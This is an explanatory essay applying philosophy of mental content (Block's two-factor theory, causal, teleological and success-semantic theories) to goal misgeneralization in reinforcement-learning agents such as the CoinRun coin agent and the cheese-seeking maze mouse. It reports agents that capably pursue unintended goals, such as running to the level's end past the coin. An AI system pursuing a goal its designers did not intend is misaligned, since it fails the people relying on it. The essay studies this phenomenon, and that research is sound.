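# How interpretability and behavioral tests bear on the role and reference of a trained agent's goals

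## Background: a goal's internal role, its external reference, and the cheese and coin agents

An AI agent that learns by trial and error can end up pursuing something other than what its designers rewarded. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. One of them used CoinRun, a platform game in which the player starts at the left of a level and gets past enemies and obstacles to collect a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, and the agent learned to reach it reliably. When the researchers placed the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it and continued competently to the end of the level. The agent's goal may have been the coin, which it failed to recognize in an unfamiliar spot, or its goal may have been something else all along, such as reaching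 the far end.

The same group trained a second agent, a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The cheese was in the upper right corner of every training maze, and when the researchers later placed it at random, the mouse still headed for the corner. The question of what either agent wanted is about the content of its goal. Philosophers use "content" for how a belief, wish or intention represents the world, and they have argued for fifty years over how much of it depends on what goes on inside the head.

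### Role and reference on Twin Earth

In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet identical to Earth except that its lakes and rain consist of a different compound, XYZ. No one on either planet has ever observed a difference between the two liquids. Block (1986) used the story to think about action in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*. A man on Earth and his exact duplicate on Twin Earth both have their trousers on fire. Each man is standing in front of a swimming pool, tells himself that water puts out fires, and jumps in.

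The two men's thoughts have the same *conceptual role*. The same sensations cause them, they combine with other thoughts in the same way, and they lead to the same leap. But they differ in *reference*, the things in the world that they are about. The man on Earth is thinking about H2O, and his twin, who has never come across any, is thinking about XYZ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* defines *narrow content* as content that any exact duplicate of the thinker must share. *Wide* or *broad* content also depends on the thinker's surroundings. Block warns that the names are misleading, because wide content does not include narrow content. Thoughts can also have the same reference but different roles. Someone who has never learned that Cicero and Tully are the same man may know that Cicero gave speeches but be unable to use the fact that Tully did.

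Block proposes a *two-factor theory*, on which content consists of both an internal role (the *role factor*) and an external reference (the *reference factor*). Hartry Field, Colin McGinn and Brian Loar had already defended views of this kind, and Block describes his own as something like theirs.

Block uses "role" to mean a causal role described at a certain level of abstraction. He compares it to the culinary role of herring, which includes their effects on human dinners but not any amusement they give penguins. Similarly, a state's conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that bear on inference, deliberation and decision. It extends only from the senses to bodily movement.

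Narrow meaning explains action. What the two men have in common is enough to explain why both jump, and the chemistry of the pools adds nothing. Narrow meaning also determines what a word would refer to in each context. If the twin had grown up on Earth, his word "water" would have referred to H2O. Wide meaning depends on what the words actually refer to, and it too can help predict behavior. If people avoid open spaces however they describe them to themselves, an observer can guess Fred's route without knowing what Fred calls the square.

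Block holds that a state's role determines what kind of connection to the world counts as reference, but not what the state refers to. A *theory of reference* is an account of which facts make a state refer to one thing rather than another. Suppose historians discovered that Moses did none of the things the Bible reports. Most people would conclude that Moses had not done them, not that he had never existed. This fact about how names function in our thinking supports some theories of reference over others. Such theories may appeal to causes, history or successful action, and Block's argument does not depend on which is right.

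The internal factor has drawn the most criticism. Jerry Fodor once accused Block of a "fallacy of subtraction", of assuming that what remains of meaning without its relation to the world is still semantic. Block thought the dispute was merely verbal and was content to call narrow meaning a determinant of meaning. Fodor later treated narrow content as a mapping from contexts to truth conditions. Robert Stalnaker and others objected that such a mapping has no truth conditions of its own and so is arguably not content (Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language*). *The Components of Content* (Chalmers, 1995) tries to give narrow content its own truth conditions. Its internal component is a function that takes a possible world, with a thinker and a time marked in it, and returns a referent. For "water" it returns, very roughly, the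 dominant clear, drinkable liquid around the marked thinker, which is H2O here and XYZ there. Trained agents can be studied without settling this dispute, since both sides grant that duplicates share something that helps explain what they do.

Tyler Burge disputes even the explanatory claim. He argues that we usually identify a thing's causal powers relative to a normal environment, whereas the case for narrow content assumes that they lie wholly within the thing. For example, even if surgeons could swap a heart for a similar organ whose function is to pump waste, it would still be reasonable to count the two as different organs. The same argument applies to a trained agent, since its training environment is an obvious candidate for its normal one.

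Philosophers also disagree about where a conceptual role ends. Gilbert Harman held that conceptual roles extend into the world, so that part of what makes something the concept of red is its involvement in perceiving red objects. Block replied that Harman's long-armed role seems to combine both factors under one name, and that ending it at the skin restores the two-factor theory. In an artificial agent, the equivalent of the skin is easy to locate because the network comprises everything between the pixels it receives and the button presses it outputs. Exact duplicates are also easy to make, since anyone with the network's file can copy it and run the copy in a different game.

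A harder question, which Block called the crucial one for his theory, is when two roles count as the same. If one person infers danger from "tiger" and another does not, it is unclear whether they mean the same thing by the word, and Block had no principled way to separate inferences that affect meaning from those that don't. He suggested replacing the choice between same and different with degrees of similarity. The same difficulty arises for two networks that play alike after separate training runs, because their internal workings may have little in common.

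### From beliefs to goals

Most of Block's examples concern beliefs, but one concerns preferences. He imagines a tour bus with half its passengers from Earth and half from Twin Earth. The Earthlings prefer drinking water to drinking gasoline. The Twin Earthlings would reach for the same glass, but they don't have this preference because they have no thoughts about water. Block's point is that a psychologist who sorted the passengers by wide content would have to attribute a large difference in their attitudes to a factor that doesn't affect a single protein or synapse.

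Goals differ from beliefs in their *direction of fit*. A belief is supposed to fit the world, whereas the world is supposed to fit a desire. In the terms of the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes*, beliefs have truth conditions and desires have satisfaction conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports little sign of a consensus on what "fit" literally means. In *Direction of Fit*, Kissine (2007) gives an example in which one person believes that it will rain tomorrow, another wants it to, and the day stays dry. The world fails to fit both the belief and the desire, so the metaphor does not explain how they differ. Kissine's solution is to separate the object of a state from how the mind presents that object, which brings back the distinction between wide and narrow content.

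A *goal state* is an internal state that directs action toward an outcome, rather than registering how things are. It produces action together with whatever beliefs or similar states the agent has. On the most widely held kind of theory of desire, to desire something is to be disposed to act to bring it about. More careful versions say that the disposition is to take whatever actions one *believes* are likely to bring it about. The role of belief matters for the coin agent, because a goal of getting the coin, combined with a rigid assumption that coins are at the far right, produces the same path as a goal of getting to the far right.

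The reference of a goal state determines what would satisfy it. *Desire satisfaction and its discontents* (Farokhi Kakesh, 2023) defends the standard view that the world satisfies a desire that *p* if and only if *p* obtains. If Nora desires tea, there is a fact about whether owning a cup of it would satisfy her desire or whether she must drink it, and whether it has to be soon. In the coin agent's training, many outcomes happened at almost the same moment, including touching the coin, reaching the end wall and ending the episode, and the goal state might have been about any of them.

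None of this assumes that a game-playing network has a mind. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, deliberately uses weaker notions than belief and desire for AI systems, replacing beliefs with models of the world and desires with goals. A thermostat may have no desires in the ordinary sense, but Chalmers thinks it plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has 70 degrees as its goal.

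### Policies, rewards and critics

In reinforcement learning, a system acts in an environment while a training algorithm adjusts it to earn more *reward*, a number that the designers' formula assigns to what happens at each step. In CoinRun, collecting the coin earned a reward of 10 and everything else earned 0. The system's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action based on what it observes. The coin and cheese agents' policies were neural networks that took the pixels of the screen as input. Reward was not a separate input. It affected the networks only through the adjustments made during training, so when the trained coin agent passed the coin by, it received no signal that it had missed anything.

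The training method used an actor and a critic. The *critic* estimates how much reward is likely to follow from the present situation. The *actor*, which is the policy, learns to choose actions that do well by the critic's estimates, and it alone controls behavior. The actor and the critic can each have a goal, and the two goals may not match. In CoinRun, the critic set the highest value on being up against the end wall, but when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor went straight through it and kept going right.

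Whether to look for a desire in the actor or the critic depends partly on one's theory of desire. A theory based on action favors the actor. Timothy Schroeder has argued instead that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. On that view, the critic looks like the better place to search, though it may seem strange to locate a desire in a component that doesn't select actions.

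An agent's *training distribution* is the range of environments it meets in training and how often it meets each one. CoinRun's automatically generated levels vary a great deal, but in training the coin was always at the end, so the variety did not separate reaching the coin from reaching the end. A *shifted environment* is a test environment that breaks a correlation like this one. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), which studies newer cheese-seeking mice, calls a level non-distinguishing if a mouse that seeks the cheese and a mouse that seeks the corner do equally well by the same route, and distinguishing if it separates the two.

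### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco and colleagues define *goal misgeneralization* as follows. An agent trained on a reward $R$ enters a shifted environment and earns little reward there, because it continues to act capably yet appears to optimize a different reward $R'$. They call $R$ the *intended objective* and $R'$ the *behavioral objective*. To make "appears to optimize" precise, they compare two explanations of the path $\tau$ that the system takes. Either an agent pursuing some reward function produced it, or a "device" did, following some policy without aiming at anything. Each explanation gets a probability by averaging over its candidates, weighted by how plausible they were beforehand:

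$$p_{\rm agt}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R), \qquad p_{\rm dev}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p_{\rm dev}(\tau \mid d)\,\eta_{\rm dev}(d).$$

Goal misgeneralization occurs when test reward is low and $p_{\rm agt}(\tau)$ is on average the larger of the two. The same quantities give each candidate objective $R$ a probability proportional to $p_{\rm agt}(\tau \mid R)\,\eta_{\rm agt}(R)$.

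The comparison separates a wrong goal from a loss of skill. In a small grid world, where the calculation is feasible, it gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy was an agent when the policy reliably walked to the goal's former location. It gave 0.07 for a policy that had memorized one route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in large environments and that a sensible prior over objectives is hard to write down. For the coin and the cheese, they relied on watching what the agents did.

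*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows the same contrast within a single agent, which had learned to visit colored spheres in the correct order by following an expert partner. When the experimenters turned its view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and did nothing coherent. When they gave it a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, it skilfully followed that partner past every obstacle while accumulating negative rewards. The paper's definition of goal misgeneralization is stricter than the earlier one in that the agent must be capable of the intended goal in the new setting, meaning roughly that a little further tuning would bring out good performance. It is looser in that it applies outside reinforcement learning and does not require any internal representation of a goal.

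Goal misgeneralization differs from a badly specified reward. When a reward is badly specified, the designers' formula fails to capture what they want, and the system misbehaves while scoring well. An agent that misgeneralizes scores poorly, even though the formula may be correct, as was the reward of 10 for the coin. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives a formal account of how correct training can still go wrong. Suppose two objectives make exactly the same policies optimal in every training environment, but in some other environment every policy that is optimal for the second objective does very poorly on the first. If training guarantees only a capable agent that does well on the first objective in the training environments, it may produce an agent that pursues the second.

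Calling the coin agent's failure goal misgeneralization does not tell us what goal the agent had. Langosco and colleagues introduce the term with an agent that "might not recognize the coin" in a new position, and later suggest that their own agent had learned to move right. Both cases fit the definition, which is based only on reward and behavior.

### The simple mapping

Researchers might learn more by studying the network's internals or by testing its behavior. They can read its *activations* (the numbers it computes while processing an input) and alter them to see what the network does differently. They can also leave the network alone and change its environment. On a simple mapping, internal analysis reveals a goal's role, and behavior across environments reveals its reference. For the coin agent, that would mean tracing how the network turns pixels into running, and moving the coin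 and the wall to learn what the agent is running to reach.

The idea is quite plausible. A goal's role lies between input and output, where the activations are, and its reference depends on the outside world, which an experimenter changes by moving a coin. Chalmers likewise holds that working out a system's goals may require facts about its environment as well as computational facts about the system.

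Both halves of the mapping are doubtful, though. Chalmers also observes that researchers often decide what a unit in a network represents by finding which features of the world make it fire. If a unit responds to cats, that is some evidence that it represents cats, and researchers get this evidence by looking inside the network. The twins cast doubt on the other half. They jump into their pools in exactly the same way, so nobody could tell from their movements that they are thinking about different liquids. A coin-seeking agent and a wall-seeking agent, by contrast, move differently once the coin has moved, and on Block's account two agents that respond differently to the same input differ in role.

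## What would count as evidence of role and of reference

Role is easier to test for than reference, because it is a pattern of causes and effects, and researchers can record or alter anything that happens inside a network. Philosophers disagree about which facts determine reference. Depending on the theory, it is determined by how the agent is now disposed to act, what happened in its training, or what it would go on to learn. These theories imply different referents for the coin agent's goal, so anyone looking for evidence of what that goal refers to has to choose a theory, at least provisionally.

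### Four requirements for a goal's role

Suppose researchers find a pattern of activations in a maze-running network and suspect that it is the agent's goal. If they are right, the pattern should carry information about the agent's destination. If the agent heads for different places in different mazes while the pattern stays the same, the pattern does not select where it goes. The agent could still have a goal. The coin agent, for example, may always run right because training built that tendency into its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed afterwards. No activation would then need to distinguish running right from any alternative.

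Networks can carry information they never use, so researchers also need to show that changing the pattern changes the agent's behavior to match. If they replace the pattern with the one for another destination, the agent should head there. If it takes its old route instead, either the network wasn't using the pattern or another part of the network held the same information and compensated. If the agent just runs into walls, the researchers have damaged it without giving it a new goal.

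A belief could pass both of these tests. If a cheese-seeking mouse has an internal state that registers where the cheese is, altering that state will send the mouse somewhere else. Researchers disagree about whether one channel in a maze network is a goal or a belief of this sort. A further test is therefore needed to distinguish goals from beliefs and habits. One option is to put two objects in the maze, such as cheese and a gem, and alter the state without changing the agent's information about either object. If the state is a goal, this should change which object the agent goes for. A state that only shifts the apparent position of the cheese is closer to a belief, and one that sets off a fixed series of movements is closer to a habit.

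Finally, the state must combine flexibly with new information. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, call this "perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behavior". For example, a runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching helps starts to stretch. A state that failed this requirement would drive the same movements whatever the agent learned.

Goals should combine with each other as well, and Abel and Ho show that this differs from blending the behaviors that the goals produce. They imagine a rat whose goal is either to reach a big cheese and a small blue one or to reach the same big cheese and a small pink one. The best route for each goal includes a detour to the small cheese. Averaging the two routes might send the rat straight to the big cheese, missing both small ones. Combining the goals before planning gives a route that collects all three. An experimenter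 who could switch on two suspected goal states at once could look for this difference. A new route that serves both goals would be good evidence of goals, while an average of the old routes would suggest that the states encode movements.

Abel and Ho do not present rational control and flexible combination as strict conditions for having a goal, and all four requirements are probably best treated as matters of degree. For example, a state might combine well with information about obstacles but badly with information about where the coin is.

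### Goal or habit: reward devaluation

Psychologists use *reward devaluation* to distinguish goals from habits in rats. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food may press because it wants the food, or because the sight of the lever has come to trigger pressing. The two explanations predict the same behavior while the food keeps coming. In the classic procedure, which Anthony Dickinson's work made standard in the 1980s, the rat first learns to press the lever. The experimenters then take it away from the lever and make it ill after it eats the food, until it no longer wants any. Finally, they return it to the lever and count its presses.

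No food arrives during this last stage, so the rat can't learn on the spot that pressing now leads to something nasty. A rat that presses less must therefore be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings the food and that the food is bad, while a rat that presses as before is acting from habit. Rats tended to press less if their training had been moderate and to keep pressing if it had been long, so a movement can begin as the pursuit of a goal and become a habit without looking any different.

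Abel and Ho give a different kind of example, in which experimenters move the water in a maze to see whether the rat soon stops going to the old place. The rat wants water as much as before, so this tests whether its goal combines with new knowledge about where the water is. Making the rat ill instead tests whether its behavior depends on what it wants.

Neither test transfers easily to the coin agent. Its weights don't change after training, so a bad experience couldn't give it an aversion to coins. Researchers could train it further with a penalty for touching them, but this would be like shocking the rat at the lever. The extra training might build a new habit without showing whether the old behavior had a goal behind it. Researchers could also suppress the suspected goal state directly, which would amount to devaluing the coins.

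Moving the coin was equivalent to moving the water, and the agent kept going to the old place. By the standards of animal experiments, that looks like a habit. It is an odd habit, though, because the agent was flexible in how it reached that fixed destination, getting past obstacles in levels it had never seen.

### Causal theories and the disjunction problem

The simplest theories of reference start from causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* illustrates the idea with a photograph of one of two identical twins, Judy and Trudy. The photograph looks equally like both, but it is of Judy because she was in front of the camera. Likewise, thoughts of dogs might be about dogs because dogs cause them. In Fred Dretske's informational version, an internal state $N$ *indicates* a condition $F$ if, given normal background conditions, $F$ is certain to hold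 whenever $N$ occurs.

Let $N$ be a state in the coin agent's network that becomes active as the agent closes in on the end of a level. In training,

$$P(\text{coin} \mid N) = P(\text{right end} \mid N) = 1.$$

The state indicates both the coin and the right end, and the theory gives no reason to prefer either. The goal might also be to reach whichever comes first, or to reach a coin that is at the right end. These four goals coincided in every training level, so only new levels can distinguish them.

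| What the goal might be about | Coin at the right end | Agent touches a coin midway | Agent reaches an end with no coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The coin | satisfied | satisfied | unsatisfied |
| The right end | satisfied | unsatisfied | satisfied |
| The coin or the right end | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |
| A coin at the right end | satisfied | unsatisfied | unsatisfied |

New levels raise a further difficulty, which Jerry Fodor named the *disjunction problem*. Suppose the agent reaches the right end of a level where there is no coin, and $N$ becomes active anyway. If $N$ means that a coin is near, this is a mistake. But if a state represents whatever causes it, then $N$ means "coin or right end", because the empty end has now caused it too, and there is no mistake. On this theory, every apparent error becomes part of the content. Collecting more data does not help, because each new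 cause makes the disjunction longer.

Counting only what causes the state under normal conditions works fairly well for someone who mistakes a fox for a dog in thick fog, but it doesn't settle whether the coin agent's state refers to the coin or to the right end of the level. The natural choice of normal conditions for that agent is the training levels, where the coin was always at the right end.

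Causal theories also fit perceptions better than they fit goals. The coin agent starts running before any coin comes into view, and touching the coin at the end of a level cannot have caused the running at the start. Thoughts about tomorrow raise the same problem, because a future day cannot cause a present thought. A causal theorist would probably have to start with the states the agent uses to recognize coins and walls, and then explain the goal's content as derived from theirs.

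### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor's own solution relies on the fact that some causal links depend on others. Dogs cause "dog" thoughts, and so do some foxes, because they look like dogs. The fox link depends on the dog link, so if dogs stopped causing the thoughts, foxes would stop too. Dogs would still cause them if foxes stopped, perhaps because the thinker's eyesight improved. Because the dependence runs only one way, the thought is about dogs. *Fodor’s Asymmetric Dependency Theory* treats this idea as central to Fodor's account of representation.

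To apply it to the coin agent, we would ask whether the right end would still activate $N$ if coins no longer did, and whether coins would still activate $N$ if the right end no longer did. If the right end would but coins would not, then the coin link depends on the link to the right end, and $N$ is about the right end. The agent goes to the end of the level whether or not there is a coin there, which is weak evidence for this interpretation.

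Reading the dependence historically gives the opposite verdict, because the network would never have learned to respond to the right end if coins had brought no reward. But Fodor meant the dependence to hold among the thinker's present dispositions, whatever their history. Applying his theory therefore requires an experiment on the trained network, in which researchers remove its sensitivity to each feature in turn and check whether the link to the other survives. Both links might survive, in which case the theory would give no answer.

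Causal theorists have not agreed on how to identify the causes that fix content. The encyclopedia repeatedly objects that their proposals risk presupposing the meaning they are supposed to explain. Fodor's proposal faces a version of this problem, since it is natural to think that the link between foxes and the thought depends on the link between dogs and the thought because the thought already means dog.

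### What training selected the state for

*Teleological* theories of content rely on the fact that a thing can have a function it fails to perform, as a heart that has stopped beating still has the function of pumping blood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, their defenders usually hold that a thing's function is what natural selection, or a similar process, favored it for doing. David Papineau applies this to desires, holding that a desire is satisfied by the effect that led a past selection process to favor it. For desires acquired within a lifetime, the process is learning and the effect is a reward.

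Training a network resembles selection closely enough for many purposes. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes an important difference: mutations are random, whereas a training algorithm adjusts weights to reduce errors. It argues that both processes nonetheless create a clear sense of a goal, and of normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. In CoinRun, only the coin brought reward, so whatever state drives the agent rightward survived training because it led to coins. On Papineau's theory, that state therefore refers to getting the coin, and it misfires when the agent runs past one.

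Dretske saw a problem with verdicts of this kind. Some ocean bacteria contain tiny magnets that pull them toward magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free mud, where they thrive. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them upward to their deaths. The magnets are then in error if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but they have worked perfectly if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Selection favored both, since the bacteria found the mud by following the field. Similarly, the coin agent got its coins by running right.

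Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a still closer parallel. A mutation gives these imaginary creatures a brain state that red things trigger and that they enjoy, so every morning they climb the nearest hill to see the sunrise. This keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. Pietroski holds that the kimu want to see red. If someone planted a red flag among a crowd of snorf, the kimu would eagerly join them. But on Ruth Millikan's theory, the brain state's content is the condition that explains why it was useful in the past, which is the absence of snorf. Millikan accepts this result. The coin corresponds to the absence of snorf, because it explains why the agent's behavior was rewarded, and the right end corresponds to the color red.

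On Karen Neander's teleological theory, by contrast, the kimu's brain state represents red. Neander holds that a perceptual state represents the kind of cause that selection favored the system for responding to. Selection cannot favor a sensitivity that the system never had, and the kimu never detected snorf. The theory covers only perception, but one can extend it to the coin agent. If the trained network never responded to coins, its goal cannot be about coins. If it responded to both coins and walls, the two are again tied as candidates for what the goal is about. On this extended theory, findings about the network's internals bear directly on reference.

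We must also choose which effect in a chain the goal refers to. The agent's button presses moved it to the right, which led to contact with the coin, which led to the reward. Training favored all of these effects. Papineau has proposed a rule for picking one effect from such a chain, but philosophers dispute whether it works. The reward is an especially awkward candidate, because every agent trained in this way would then have the same goal.

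Teleological theories also imply that some differences in reference can't be detected by any test of the agent. Suppose two teams train the same network on the same levels, with the same starting weights and the same sequence of random numbers. One team gives the agent 10 points for touching the coin and the other gives it 10 points for reaching the end wall, but in every level the agent does both at the same instant. Both runs then make the same adjustments to the weights and produce identical networks. On Papineau's theory, one agent's goal is still about coins and the other's is about walls. Nobody could tell which was which by inspecting the networks or watching them play, because the evidence would be in the training records.

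Some philosophers reject the theory because it makes content depend on history. Donald Davidson imagined Swampman, a creature that comes into being by chance and is physically indistinguishable from an ordinary person. Swampman has no history of selection, so on a strict teleological theory its thoughts are about nothing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) treats the case as isolating a central question about AI, whether content needs the right historical origin or can also come from learning, design and a state's role in a system. Nicholas Shea loosens the historical requirement. He looks for outcomes that a system produces robustly, across a range of inputs and conditions, and that natural selection, learning or a contribution to the system's own survival has stabilized. He also allows functions that come from design. For the coin agent, both learning and design seem to favor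 the coin.

### What would satisfy the goal

*Success semantics* starts from Frank Ramsey's idea that the truth of beliefs is connected with the success of the actions based on them. Shojaeenejad's *Success Semantics* (2017) defends the theory as the external half of a two-factor account like Block's. On this theory, a state is the belief that there is a desk in the room because it combines with the agent's desires to cause behavior that would fulfill them if there were a desk in the room. A state is a desire for some outcome because it tends to cause behavior that would bring the outcome about if the agent's beliefs were true.

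On the most natural reading, the coin agent succeeds. If it has an accurate picture of the level, its goal state takes it to the right-hand end, so the goal is about that end. The agent achieves this goal almost every time, wherever the coin is. This reading depends only on the agent's dispositions, not on what earned the reward.

It also assumes that we already know what the agent believes. If the agent believes that coins are always at the far right, the same behavior shows a desire for the coin together with a false belief. Shojaeenejad treats this circularity as one of the main problems for success semantics, since the content of beliefs and the content of desires each depend on the other.

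J. T. Whyte tried to break the circle with a set of basic desires whose content does not depend on beliefs. The object of a basic desire is the outcome that makes the desire go away and, in doing so, reinforces the behavior that led to it. In the coin agent's training, touching the coin ended the pursuit and the reward reinforced the preceding moves, which favors the coin as the object of the agent's desire. After training there is no reinforcement, so the only test left is what makes the agent stop. The agent did not stop at the permeable wall, so perhaps its goal was never to arrive anywhere.

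Shojaeenejad objects that the wrong thing can reinforce basic desires of Whyte's kind. Fake chocolate with the right taste, smell and crunch reinforces the desire for chocolate as effectively as real chocolate does. Shojaeenejad proposes starting with immediate desires for sensations, such as a chocolate-like taste, and building up the content of beliefs and more complex desires from there. It is unclear what the starting point would be for a game-playing network, which may have no sensations. The closest equivalent is perhaps the reward, but the policy never receives it as an input.

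### Room for mistakes

The philosopher Mark Perlman suspects that the hidden motive for two-factor theories is to make misrepresentation possible, although their defenders usually present them as a way to accommodate both Twin Earth and cases like Cicero and Tully. If role were the whole of content, every use of a concept would help to determine its meaning, so no use could be a misuse. The reference factor is supposed to supply a standard that use can fail to meet. Perlman argues that it fails to do this, because when the two factors point to different meanings, we cannot give either one precedence without begging the question.

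The coin agent illustrates Perlman's worry. The role of its goal suggests that the goal refers to the right-hand end, while its training history suggests that it refers to the coin. Calling the agent mistaken assumes that history determines what the goal refers to, whereas calling it successful assumes that role does. A two-factor theorist can reply that we don't need to choose, since reference settles whether the goal has been satisfied and role explains what the agent does. This seems right, but any diagnosis of a mistake is then only as good as the theory of reference behind it, and the available theories have problems. Altschul (2015), for example, counts the disjunction problem as a serious shortcoming of both teleological and causal theories.

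Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, looks for the standard of error in the agent's own ability to detect mistakes. Buckner starts with a dilemma for Dretske, who held that learning recruits an internal state to control behavior because of what the state indicates. If a state must have been perfectly correlated with its content during learning, the content is determinate, but real learning almost never meets that condition. If a weaker correlation is enough, too many candidate contents qualify. CoinRun adds a further problem for Dretske, because the correlation in training was perfect and there were still two candidates.

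Buckner proposes that a state's content is whatever the state would tend to track better if error-correcting learning changed it in a given environment. An animal that takes a plastic decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these fail to appear, it adjusts which features it relies on, and over time these adjustments make the state track ducks better. The state was therefore about ducks all along, even though decoys could set it off. The animal must compute the errors itself. Buckner sets aside systems in which an outside judge supplies the right answers, because the judge would then be doing what the theory is meant to explain.

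Buckner hopes that the theory will help with a dispute about chimpanzees, which avoid taking food that a dominant rival can see. Researchers have argued for two decades over whether the chimpanzees represent what the rival *sees* or only the direction of its gaze, even though they agree about all the data. Buckner thinks they should run new behavioral experiments to study how a chimpanzee revises its expectations when those turn out wrong.

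The theory's verdict on the coin agent depends on how the agent is trained next. If training resumed on levels with scattered coins, running to the wall would often earn no reward, and the adjustments would push the agent toward coins. On the original levels, nothing would need correcting, so the tie would remain. The deployed agent no longer learns, so it is doubtful that the theory applies to it. It is also unclear whether reward counts as the agent itself detecting an error, since the designers wrote the reward formula.

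### An externalist account of AI content

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever developed an account specifically for AI systems in *Making AI Intelligible* (2024). Their running example is an imaginary credit-scoring network that labels a loan applicant "high risk". They argue that studying the computation that produced the label is the wrong way to find out what it means. Cappelen and Dever are *externalists*, who hold that content depends on a system's surroundings and history. They take theories of human language and thought, remove the features peculiar to humans, and apply the rest to machines.

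One of these theories is Saul Kripke's account of names, on which an initial event attaches a name to a thing and later uses inherit the connection. For Cappelen and Dever, training can serve as the initial event, connecting a network's output to a property in the world. This connection can survive some bad data. If a few applicants in the training set were mislabeled, the network's output need not mean "high risk or mislabeled", just as a name does not change its bearer every time someone applies it to the wrong person. Cappelen and Dever also draw on teleological theories, but acknowledge Fodor's complaint that functions leave content indeterminate.

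The coin agent is a harder case than the credit scorer, whose output is an English phrase that people already used before the network existed. The coin agent outputs button presses, and nobody named its goal state. The coin and the wall were also both present whenever anchoring could have happened. The designers' intentions might make the coin the referent, since that is what they meant to reward. But if their intentions determine reference, then an agent's goal refers to what its designers wanted almost by default, and learning what it refers to would tell them very little about what the agent will do.

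### Preferences over behavior

Abel and Ho also divide goals into two parts, but their parts are form and meaning, a distinction they borrow from linguistics. In reinforcement learning, the form is the reward function together with a rule for adding rewards up over time. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself. Abel and Ho propose that the meaning of rewards is a preference over policies, that is, a ranking of ways of behaving. Two reward functions have the same meaning if they produce the same ranking.

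Rewards that look quite different can pass this test. One case is *reward shaping*, in which designers add bonuses for progress along the way. A runner whose goal is to finish a marathon in under four hours might reward herself for improving on yesterday's time. If she does only that, her best plan is to slow down and improve over and over again. She must also penalize herself for falling back. In general, a bonus is safe if it equals the change in some measure $\Phi$ of how promising the situation is. With a discount factor $\gamma$ that makes later rewards count for less, the bonus for moving from state $s_t$ to state $s_{t+1}$ is $\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$, and over a long run these bonuses cancel:

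$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

The total depends only on where the agent starts, so it is the same for every policy and does not change their ranking. The form of a goal can also limit what it means. In earlier work, Abel and others proved that some ways of sorting policies into acceptable and unacceptable cannot be captured by any reward that depends only on the current state.

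A reward for the coin and a reward for the right end rank policies identically when the coin is always at the right end. In Abel and Ho's sense, the two goals therefore have the same meaning in the training levels and different meanings once the coin moves. This usefully describes what a shifted environment reveals, but a ranking of behaviors is not reference in the two-factor sense. Block's twins both rank jumping into the pool above standing still, although their thoughts refer to different liquids. Abel and Ho suspect that a preference relation can express any goal that relates to experience. A teleological theorist would disagree, because on that theory the networks that the two teams trained have different goals even though they have the same preferences in every environment.

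## Behavior of trained agents in changed environments

To find out what a trained agent is pursuing, an experimenter can build game levels in which two outcomes no longer coincide and watch which one the agent brings about. Koch, Langosco and colleagues did this with four agents in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), the first version of their 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization. The agents played games adapted from Procgen, a collection of arcade-style games in which a program generates each level.

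Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, the group counted a system as having a goal if describing it as pursuing that goal helps to predict what it does. By this standard, two descriptions that predict the same behavior in every level tested are equally good, so a test can separate two goals only if they predict different behavior in the levels the experimenter chose. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* similarly treats a level as distinguishing only relative to a chosen pair of goals. A level can therefore separate reaching the coin from reaching the end wall without separating reaching the end wall from moving right.

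### The moved coin

The CoinRun test broke the link between the coin and the right-hand end of the level by putting the coin in a random but reachable place. The agent sometimes ran into the coin by accident on its way to the end. Koch and colleagues counted two kinds of failure: dying or getting stuck, and reaching the end without the coin. They considered two candidate goals, the coin and the end of the level. Their count would not have shown whether the agent was aiming for something else near the end.

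The result rules out the simplest version of a coin goal, in which the agent recognizes a coin anywhere and goes to get it. The agent's goal could still be to reach the end of the level, reach the end wall, move right, or get coins that are at the right-hand end. The agent may also have the goal of getting coins but be unable to recognize them in a new place.

Two results suggest that the agent wasn't steering toward the coins it occasionally picked up. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way and ran it on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them, but a program that chose at random between three ways of moving right got it in 55.50%, and the trained agent's small advantage may come from being better at staying alive. Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible in their own replication, and their agent earned almost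 exactly the same reward as before. If it had been steering toward coins, hiding them should have lowered its reward.

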